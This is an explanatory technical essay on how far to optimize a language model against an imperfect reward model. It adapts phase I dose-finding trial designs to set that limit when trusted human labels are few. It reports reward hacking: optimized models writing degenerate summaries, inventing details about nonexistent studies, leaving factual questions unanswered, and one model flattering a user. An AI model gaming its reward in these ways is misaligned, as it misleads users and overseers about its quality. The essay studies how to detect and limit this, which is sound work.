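# How far to optimize an imperfect reward when trusted labels are few: setting the limit with dose-finding methods

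## The problem: an imperfect reward, a limit to find and few trusted labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for improving a language model's responses by human standards. People cannot grade every response produced in training, so developers first train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict human judgments. They then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The score is an imperfect measure of quality. A little adjustment usually improves the responses, but with a great deal of it, the score can keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. Deciding where to stop requires careful human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Medical statisticians have long worked on a similar problem, finding the highest dose of a new drug that patients can tolerate, and some of their methods may apply here.

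### A summarizer and its reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Labelers read pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model that gives any summary a single number. This number is the *proxy reward*, a computable score that the summarizing model is trained to increase. A labeler's verdict on a summary from the resulting model is a *gold label*, a trusted and costly judgment of a response's true quality. The model's *true reward* is the average it would get from an unlimited number of gold labels.

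Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model optimized against the proxy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. To find out how far this could go, the researchers optimized summarizers to different degrees against an earlier version of the reward model and had labelers judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One heavily optimized summarizer described a man's wish to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It also used the phrase "stubbornly postponees" in its summary of an unrelated post about a work computer.

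Many later experiments replace the human labelers with a model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They could then measure "true" quality as often as they liked, which no budget for human labels would have allowed. They acknowledge that this setup leaves out one source of error, the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want. Reward models also tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may match a gold model more closely than it would match people's judgments.

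### Measuring how far a model has moved

Researchers call a model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The *reference policy* is the model before anyone optimizes it against the proxy. The usual measure of how far optimization has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the optimized policy gives response y the probability p(y), and the reference policy gives it q(y), then

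KL = Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose a summarizer can write only two summaries of a post, one good and one bad, and the reference policy writes each half the time. Optimization raises the probability of the good one to 0.75. The divergence is then 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), which is 0.304 − 0.173, or about 0.13 nats. If the optimized policy always writes the good summary, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. This is the most it can reach by favoring that summary, because the reference policy already wrote it half the time. The divergence can be larger when the optimized policy favors rarer responses. A policy that always gives a response the reference policy would give once in a thousand tries has a divergence of 6.9 nats, and the summarizer that wrote about the gymnastics hobby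 had a divergence of 250 nats.

A *divergence budget* is the largest KL divergence that a developer allows. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define the task as finding the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among those whose divergence, averaged over prompts, is at most K.

### Two ways to optimize

*Best-of-n* does not require further training of the policy. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In the two-summary example, this fails only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability (1/2)ⁿ.

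*Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty* changes the model itself. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm subtracts a penalty of β × ln[p(y)/q(y)] from each score, where the coefficient β controls how strongly moving away from the reference policy is penalized. On average, this penalty equals β times the KL divergence. In the optimal solution, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

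With a proxy reward of 1 for the good summary and 0 for the bad one, the two methods give the following results.

| Setting | Probability of the good summary | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.996 | 0.67 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

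Both methods gain proxy reward by shifting probability toward high-scoring responses, and KL divergence measures this shift. A larger n yields more samples that the reference policy seldom gives, and a smaller β lowers the penalty for favoring such responses.

For real text, researchers usually compute the divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier work had assumed this formula was exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is an upper bound. It is close to the true value when each response is very improbable and n is not too large. In the two-summary example, it gives 1.2 nats for best-of-8, while the true value is 0.67. The formula gives 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, so each eightfold increase in sampling adds only about two nats.

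Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from the reference. When Stiennon and colleagues trained against one reward model with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the policies ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the reference. Divergence also rose steadily with training time in Gao and colleagues' runs. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run earlier, though they warned that this result could depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n for a comparable gain, so a divergence budget that suits one method can't be used to set the budget for the other.

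### Overoptimization

*Overoptimization* is optimization past the point where true reward starts to fall while proxy reward keeps rising. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model scores better even on new prompts, though the measure is flawed. Scoring new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal overoptimization, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system against held-out human judgments.

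Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the rise and fall of gold reward, but the fall is not always visible. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with a KL penalty and used two larger reward models as the gold standard. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, yet gold reward levelled off and dropped by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak, which they attribute to the penalty. Behavior changed a good deal even though average gold reward barely fell. Policies trained against one of the proxies left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. Whether such a policy counts as harmful depends on which failures one counts.

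No single divergence is safe for every model. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers had a divergence of 14 nats from its reference policy, and labelers liked its summaries. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 while its proxy reward rose, and its logged divergence at step 45 was about 0.007 nats. Part of the gap between the two divergences may arise because training software often logs divergence per token rather than per response. Even so, a divergence limit from one project is a poor guide for the next. Theory helps only a little. Aouad and colleagues derive a divergence budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, but their formula also depends on the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt,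 a stylized quantity that a developer cannot look up. Developers therefore have to set the limit using gold labels for the model they are training.

### Few labels and wide errors

The most obvious reason gold labels are scarce is that they take expert time. The summarization project's training data took thousands of labeler hours. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down, without having seen the post, what they thought each one meant. Specialized work costs more. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a collection of 510 legal contracts that law students and experienced attorneys annotated at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. Labels also take time to arrive. Stiennon and colleagues sent comparisons to labelers in large batches and retrained between batches. Some harm appears only when a model is in use. Lambert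 gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

Bowyer and colleagues note that test sets for specialized abilities often hold tens to hundreds of examples. A budget of 50 to 300 gold labels is in that range, and it buys less precision than one might expect. If a fraction θ of responses is bad and a developer labels N independent responses, the measured fraction has a *standard error*, the typical size of its chance error, of

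√[θ(1 − θ) / N].

For a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 labels and 3 points with 300. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so with 50 labels a developer can barely distinguish 50% from 37%. Spreading the 50 labels evenly over five settings leaves ten for each and raises the standard error at each setting to 16 points. A developer would need about 800 labels at each of two settings for a five-point difference between them to equal two standard errors.

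In the legal-reasoning example, the developers measured accuracy on 84 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. At step 30 accuracy was 44%, about 6 points lower than at step 15. Few people would have stopped the run on that evidence alone. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 points.

The formula is inaccurate when counts are small. If none of ten responses is bad, it gives a standard error of zero, even though a true rate as high as 26% would produce that result one time in twenty. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals based on this formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval (1927) or a simple Bayesian interval. Both represent the uncertainty more accurately, but it remains large when there are few labels.

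### The phase I trial

Drug developers face a similar problem with higher stakes. A phase I trial is usually the first test of a new treatment's safety. In cancer medicine, it typically aims to find the *maximum tolerated dose*, the highest dose that keeps the risk of unacceptable side effects under control. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The investigators list the doses in order and define a *dose-limiting toxicity*, a side effect severe enough to count against a dose. They give a low dose to a small cohort, often three patients, count the toxicities, and decide whether the next cohort should receive more. The search approaches the limit from below, so most patients never receive a dose far above it. The investigators want a dose with a probability of toxicity close to a target, commonly between 20% and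 33%. In one trial described in the paper, of the cancer drug rViscumin, the target was 20% and the starting dose was 10 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. After 37 patients, the investigators selected 5,600 nanograms per kilogram, which had an estimated toxicity risk of 16%. The estimate for the next dose up was 31%.

### The question

Here, the dose becomes a *level*, one setting of optimization strength on an ordered ladder, such as a value of n or a cap on divergence. The toxicity becomes a *harm event*, a failure that a gold label marks as present or absent in one response. With 50 to 300 gold labels, a developer must find how high they can go on the ladder without using many labels on levels that are too high or settling for a level so low that it gives up most of the benefit.

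Dose-finding designs choose each new level of optimization based on the labels so far. Some follow fixed counting rules, and others fit a curve that relates level to harm. They can work with few labels because they assume that harm rises with the level, and the curve-fitting designs also assume something about the curve's shape. Early-stopping rules are simpler. The developer follows a single training run and halts it when a chosen signal stops improving, such as the score on held-out gold labels. These rules seldom come with a stated probability of stopping too late. Distribution-free tests put a stated limit on the chance of approving a level whose harm rate is above the target, and they assume nothing about the shape of the curve. However, they usually require more labels or lead to a lower level, and with 50 labels this could mean losing most of the benefit of optimization.

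## How true reward changes as divergence grows

How many gold labels a developer needs depends partly on the shape of the curve that relates optimization to true reward. A sharp peak takes fewer labels to find than a gentle one, and if the curve levels off, there may be no peak worth looking for.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this curve carefully. They set the reference policy's average gold reward to zero, scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one, and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, gold reward R closely followed

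R = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b·ln d).

The coefficient a mostly controls the early gain, and b controls how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated worse.

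Both coefficients depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold reward peaked at a greater divergence and a higher value. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy gained less from optimization.

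Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain why gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. As the proxy rises, the true reward then also rises on average, but more slowly. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings an average of half a point of true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

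The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's score rose throughout as the number of samples increased, while the gold score fell and then rose again. Best-of-10 gave "A sponge" (gold score 0.48), best-of-100 gave an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 gave one about potholes (0.55).

### The peak and the break-even point

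The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2b·d, which is zero at the peak level, d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the height of the peak, but it is the position.) True reward falls back to that of the reference policy at the break-even level, d = a/b, which is twice the peak's d. Since KL divergence is d squared, the peak lies at a quarter of the break-even divergence.

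For reinforcement learning, the slope of true reward with respect to d is a − b − b·ln d. True reward peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and breaks even at ln d = a/b, so d is e (about 2.72) times as large at break-even as at the peak. Because divergence is d², the peak occurs at 1/e², or about 1/7.4, of the break-even divergence.

With best-of-n, the gap between the peak and break-even looks much larger when measured in samples. If break-even came at n = 60,000 (10 nats), the peak would be at n = 32 (2.5 nats).

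The formulas also give how much true reward is lost by stopping before or after the peak. The table shows the gain over the reference policy as a percentage of the gain at the peak.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
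| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, and going past the peak's divergence by some factor loses more true reward than stopping short of it by the same factor. A developer who stops at half the peak's divergence gives up less than a tenth of the gain. Measuring a difference that small would take many labels.

Between the peak and the break-even level, "harm" can mean two things. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to reach four times the peak's divergence. The resulting policy keeps 61% of the peak's gain over the reference policy. This level is harmful if harm means doing worse than the best available level, but not if it means doing worse than the reference policy. The two definitions disagree over most of the range between zero and break-even, because 86% of that range lies beyond the peak under reinforcement learning and 75% under best-of-n.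 The choice of definition also affects what a developer can measure. Labelers can compare any level with the reference policy from the start, but comparing it with the peak requires finding the peak first.

A developer could fit one of these curves to early labels and calculate the peak. This is risky, especially for reinforcement learning, where the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b. The peak is at 7.4 nats when a/b is 2 and at 55 nats when a/b is 3.

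### Whether the curve turns only once

The fitted formulas have a single peak because Gao and colleagues chose formulas with that shape. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general reason to expect a single peak.

Ranking the reference policy's possible responses by proxy reward gives each one a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n selects a response at percentile u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 1 every percentile is equally likely, and with n = 64 the selected response is in the top 1% nearly half the time. The expected true reward is the average of r(u) weighted by this density, where r(u) is the mean true reward of responses at percentile u.

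Their theorem has three conditions:

- For any two settings, the ratio of the stronger setting's density to the weaker one's rises strictly with u, so more optimization always moves probability toward higher proxy scores.
- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting is continuous in u and rises strictly with it.
- True reward is bounded and never negative. (Adding a constant to a bounded reward is enough to make it nonnegative.)

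They state that under these conditions, expected true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. Best-of-n and the ideal solution of KL-penalized optimization both satisfy the conditions on the density. A real training run may not, because its intermediate policies may not match the ideal solution.

The result can take four forms, depending on whether true reward rises or falls with proxy reward at the two ends of the ranking.

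| Regime | Lowest-scoring responses | Highest-scoring responses |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises or flat | rises or flat |
| Reward hacking: improvement, then decline | rises | falls |
| "Reward grokking": decline, then improvement | falls | rises |
| Immediate decline | falls or flat | falls or flat |

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks the responses correctly, so true reward keeps improving as n grows in best-of-n sampling.

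However, the theorem is too broad as stated, because bounded true reward does not guarantee a single turning point. Suppose the average true reward is 0.2 in the bottom half of the proxy ranking, 0.6 between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 0.3 between the 90th and 99th, and 0.9 in the top 1%. The expected reward rises from 0.38 at n = 1 to 0.50 at n = 4, falls to 0.44 at n = 16, then rises to 0.58 at n = 64 and 0.85 at n = 256. A developer who stopped at the first decline would choose n = 4 and miss most of the benefit.

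Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a more careful version for best-of-n. The curve of expected true reward against n can have no more turning points than r(u) has. If r(u) has a single peak, expected true reward has at most one peak, and stopping at the first true decline is optimal. HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues built on their own theorem, also needs the extra condition that r(u) has a single peak.

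Gui and colleagues also proved that testing up to some n cannot guarantee improvement beyond it. Best-of-100 selects from the top 0.1% of responses less than a tenth of the time, so even a serious defect there has little effect on the average true reward. With n in the thousands, the same defect could dominate that average. The researchers found that such failures were rare, and limited to code generation, in existing collections of responses covering several tasks and reward models. These collections had just 32 responses per prompt, though, so we can't infer from them what happens at larger n.

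Small differences in the scores can move the turning point a long way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the proxy scores of right and wrong answers as two normal distributions. Accuracy rises and then falls when right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The turn comes at roughly

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

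When the means differ by 1, the formula gives n ≈ 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and n ≈ 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. This is the n at which the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one, so it is only a rough guide to the best n.

### How much optimization the training data can support

Aouad and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask how much gain the proxy's training data can support. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

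√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence budget in nats. While K is small, allowing more divergence helps. Once K exceeds about ln M, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly.

In their model, the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and whoever chooses the comparisons does not know which prompt will come. Under these assumptions, they prove that no policy can gain more than

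σ√[2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))].

The proof combines a limit from the divergence with a limit from the data. A reference policy chosen without information about rewards gains nothing on average. For any positive number t, a standard inequality shows that a policy within K nats of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For the limit from the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response. At best, then, the policy picks the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above their mean.

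They also show that a policy can come close to the limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which ranks them completely. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and keeps the highest-ranked. When K and p√M are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The result also holds for noisy labels, but the pattern takes more comparisons to appear.

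To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tried best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats of divergence. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. For the larger proxies, √ln M fit significantly better than ln M. When noise reversed a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95%. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with the ideal KL-penalized policy, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses.

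They advise setting K near ln(pM). With 100,000 comparisons, this gives 9.2 nats if a tenth of all responses are relevant to a typical prompt, and 4.6 nats if a thousandth are. For best-of-n, these budgets correspond to n ≈ 27,000 and n ≈ 270. Because p is unknown, the advice leaves a hundredfold range for n.

The formula can suggest which divergence levels to try first but not where to stop, because the result would not locate a peak even if p were known. The proof uses the best proxy that could be built from the comparisons, and optimizing that proxy past the budget brings little benefit but does not reduce expected true reward. Real proxies have further errors, and the theorem does not describe how quickly these cause a decline. The experiments leave the same gap, because the fitted curves describe the peak's height but not the divergence at which it occurs. Finding each peak also took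 about a million gold scores, from 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, and the experiments used neither human labels nor trained policies.

### When reward levels off

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, whereas Wang and colleagues used one, and their gold reward levelled off. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, gold reward stopped rising at step 370 of 600 and stayed flat while proxy reward kept climbing. The share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold reward rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. At the end of training, this share averaged just over 40% for policies built on a Qwen model and more than 60% for those built on a weaker Llama model, which had less real quality to gain. Gold reward did not rise and then fall under best-of-n either, at least up to n = 256, a divergence of about 4.5 nats.

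The evidence that the KL penalty caused the plateau is weak. In an exploratory run with the penalty at one-fifth of its standard strength, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. But drops at the standard setting ranged from zero to 0.10, so the drop under the weaker penalty was not unusually large. The penalty also did not keep the policies close to the reference. They ended 112 to 261 nats away, partly because divergence adds up over tokens and their responses were hundreds of tokens long.

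On a plateau like this, stopping at step 400 rather than step 600 makes little difference to average quality. Looking for the peak is also likely to mislead, because noise will produce an apparent one. Wang and colleagues simulated training runs with no real decline and compared the highest measured reward with the final one. The apparent drop averaged 0.09 standard deviations, about as large as the biggest drop in their actual runs. Smoothing the measurements reduced the simulated average to 0.02. Detecting a true drop of 0.1 standard deviations would again take about 800 individual gold labels at each of two levels.

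The start of the plateau is more useful to find. Stopping there gives a policy nearly all of the gain and less time to learn behavior that the proxy wrongly rewards. A developer can also look for the level at which a particular failure becomes too common. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. Before training, the Qwen and Llama models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. After training against the Qwen proxy, they did so in 97% and 100%. Training against the Llama proxy reduced the rates to 17% and 30%, but those policies had stopped answering most plain factual questions.

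Training against the Llama proxy appears to make invented facts less common and unanswered questions much more common, so whether it looks harmful depends on which of the two counts as the harm event. The experiment does not show at what level either failure became common. The researchers kept only the final version of each policy, so they could not check whether the rates changed steadily during training, as most dose-finding designs assume.

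### When a small divergence gives no protection

Whether a low divergence budget is safe depends on how common extreme errors are in the proxy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward at a divergence close to zero, with no gain in true reward.

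It does this by rarely giving an extremely overrated response and otherwise behaving like the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a response that scores above x with probability 1/x³. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. If a new policy gives such responses 1% of the time, its average proxy reward rises by at least 10. The divergence is about 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) minus a small correction, which comes to 0.15 nats. If the responses score above 100,000 instead, giving them only once in 10,000 responses produces the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. True reward hardly changes in either case, because almost all responses are the same as before.

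If the chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ instead, using more extreme scores does not reduce the divergence needed. The same gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats whether the policy uses scores above 1,000 or above 100,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps raising true reward, without limit if true reward is unbounded.

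The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the training process, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward would prevent the problem. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would be 13 nats from its reference and would gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward.

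This makes the decline that Gao and colleagues saw harder to explain, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses whose errors happened to be large and positive. With enough selection, the gain in true reward disappears. Gui and colleagues show that if the noise is greatest for poor responses, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random, even with normally distributed errors.

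Best-of-n gives some protection against the heavy-tail problem because it can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred would therefore take at least ten million samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much more likely a single response can become. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also proves that, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n.

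With few gold labels, a developer could easily miss this kind of failure. If 1% of a policy's responses exploit the proxy, a sample of 50 responses has a 61% chance of containing none of them. With 300, the chance is still 5%.

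## Turning the search into a dose-finding trial

To use the phase I method, a developer needs a protocol that fixes the levels, the harm event and the target rate before collecting any labels. No published study appears to have used a phase I design to set a divergence budget, so the protocol has to combine two separate literatures, and nobody has tested the combination on a real model.

The nearest published work does not use dose-finding to limit reward optimization. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) does the reverse, using machine learning to assign doses in drug trials. Other papers adjust the strength of *activation steering*, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) calls this strength a "dose" and scales it to each model. *PRISM* (2026) tests a grid of strengths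 and rejects any that lowers the rate of valid tool calls by more than 5 percentage points or raises the rate of any quality failure by more than 5 points. This resembles a tolerability limit, but *PRISM* tests the whole grid, whereas a dose-finding trial uses the results so far to choose the next dose. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes ad hoc tuning as the usual practice elsewhere.

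### The correspondence

| Phase I trial | Optimization against a proxy reward |
|---|---|
| Dose | Level: a value of n, a KL penalty coefficient or a saved point in a training run |
| Patient | One response to a randomly chosen prompt, with a gold label |
| Dose-limiting toxicity | Harm event |
| Cohort | A small batch of gold labels gathered at one level before the next decision |
| Target toxicity rate | Target rate |
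| Starting dose | The reference policy, or the lowest level above it |
| Maximum tolerated dose | Highest tolerable level |

Prompts vary as patients do, so the developer should draw them at random from the prompts the model will face in use. A patient in a trial usually gets one dose, but a model can answer the same prompt at every level of optimization. If a developer draws 64 responses to a prompt, the highest-scoring of the first 16 is also the highest-scoring of all 64 a quarter of the time, and one label then serves for both levels. However, standard designs treat patients as independent, and labels that share a prompt are not.

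The starting dose is easier to choose here than in medicine, where it can be far below the final dose. The rViscumin trial, for example, ended at 560 times its starting dose. A developer can start at n = 1, which is the reference policy, and may already know how often that policy fails.

The target rate depends on how bad the event is. A rate of 30% might be tolerable for an answer that wastes a user's time, but not for dangerous medical advice. A much lower target is hard to check, since even 300 labels may include no example of a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

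### Choosing the harm event

Trial protocols define toxicity in detail. Burnett and colleagues report that in the rViscumin trial, toxicity meant a grade 4 blood-related side effect or any other grade 3 or 4 side effect, except nausea, vomiting and fever that doctors could quickly control. The definition matters a great deal when there are few patients. During the trial, the investigators reclassified the first recorded toxicity as a milder event. Without that change, they would have selected a lower dose.

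A harm event needs an equally exact definition, and its rate should also rise with the level. Dose-finding designs rely on this *monotonicity assumption*. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025), for example, treats the higher of two neighboring doses as the more toxic one. The assumption allows results at one dose to inform estimates for doses that have barely been tried. If a cohort has no toxicities, lower doses are probably safe too, and if it has many, higher doses are probably worse.

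For best-of-n, there is a simple condition that guarantees a rising rate. Let h(u) be the probability that a response at proxy percentile u is a harm event, averaged over prompts. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected response falls at or below percentile u with probability uⁿ. The event rate is then

H(n) = h(0) + ∫ (1 − uⁿ) dh(u),

where the integral adds up the increases in h from the bottom of the ranking to the top. If h never decreases, every term grows with n or stays the same, so the event rate cannot fall. The same conclusion follows without calculus. One more draw either leaves the best response unchanged or replaces it with one that ranks higher, and a higher-ranking response is at least as likely to be a harm event.

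Many natural definitions of harm do not meet this condition. Labelers often compare pairs of responses, so a developer might count a harm event whenever the selected response loses to a fresh response from the reference policy. At n = 1, both responses come from the same policy, so the rate is 50%. With a perfect proxy, the rate is 1/(n + 1), which falls to 20% at n = 4 and 6% at n = 16. With a flawed proxy, the rate can fall at first and rise later.

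Suppose the proxy ranks responses correctly, except that the 1% it ranks highest are actually the worst. The table shows the rates of three possible harm events. A "failure" is a response whose true quality is in the bottom fifth of the reference policy's responses, and a "high-scoring failure" is one that the proxy ranks above the median.

| n | Loses to a fresh reference response | Any failure | High-scoring failure |
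|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| 16 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 64 | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| 256 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With a target of 30%, the highest tolerable level is n = 16 under all three definitions. A trial that counted losses would probably never reach that level, because half of its first labels would be harm events. Counting failures avoids this problem here, but the problem would return if the reference policy failed 40% of the time. Excluding low-scoring failures removes from the count the bad responses that optimization is already making rarer.

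The developer can therefore count a response as a harm event if a labeler judges it unacceptable and the proxy scores it above the median of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The developer can estimate this median from unlabelled samples. When n is 16 or more, nearly every selected response scores above the median, so a harm event is in effect any selected response that the labeler judges unacceptable.

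This definition does not guarantee a rising rate at every step. If responses at the 99th percentile fail less often than those at the 60th, the rate can dip. However, finding the highest tolerable level requires only that the rate cross the target once, and a weaker condition is enough for that. Suppose h(u) is below the target θ up to some percentile c and above it from there on. Then H(n) − θ has the same sign as

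∫ [h(u) − θ] (u/c)ⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, (u/c)ⁿ⁻¹ shrinks for u < c, where h(u) − θ is negative, and grows for u > c, where h(u) − θ is positive. The integral can only increase, so once the event rate passes the target, it stays above the target. For high-scoring failures, the condition requires that responses just above the median fail less often than the target rate. If they fail more often, the developer can raise the cutoff, for example to the 90th percentile.

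The harm that matters most in best-of-n fits this pattern, because the chance of drawing a bad but overrated response rises with n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this chance to derive a lower bound on the method's losses.

An event can become more common as optimization increases and still be a poor measure of harm. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an event occurs whenever the proxy exceeds the true reward by more than 1. Among responses with an average proxy score, 8% are events. Among responses that score 4 points above average, 92% are events, but their true reward is on average 2 points higher. A trial that counted these events as harm would stop the search while the responses were still improving.

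### Checking the event before the trial

Reinforcement learning has no exact counterpart to the best-of-n argument, but the ideal KL-penalized solution suggests a useful check. As 1/β increases, the rate of an event on a given prompt changes by

d(event rate) / d(1/β) = Cov(event, proxy reward),

where the covariance is over responses from the current policy. The rate starts to rise if harm events tend to get higher proxy scores than other responses to the same prompt. A developer can test this by labelling some of the reference policy's responses before any training.

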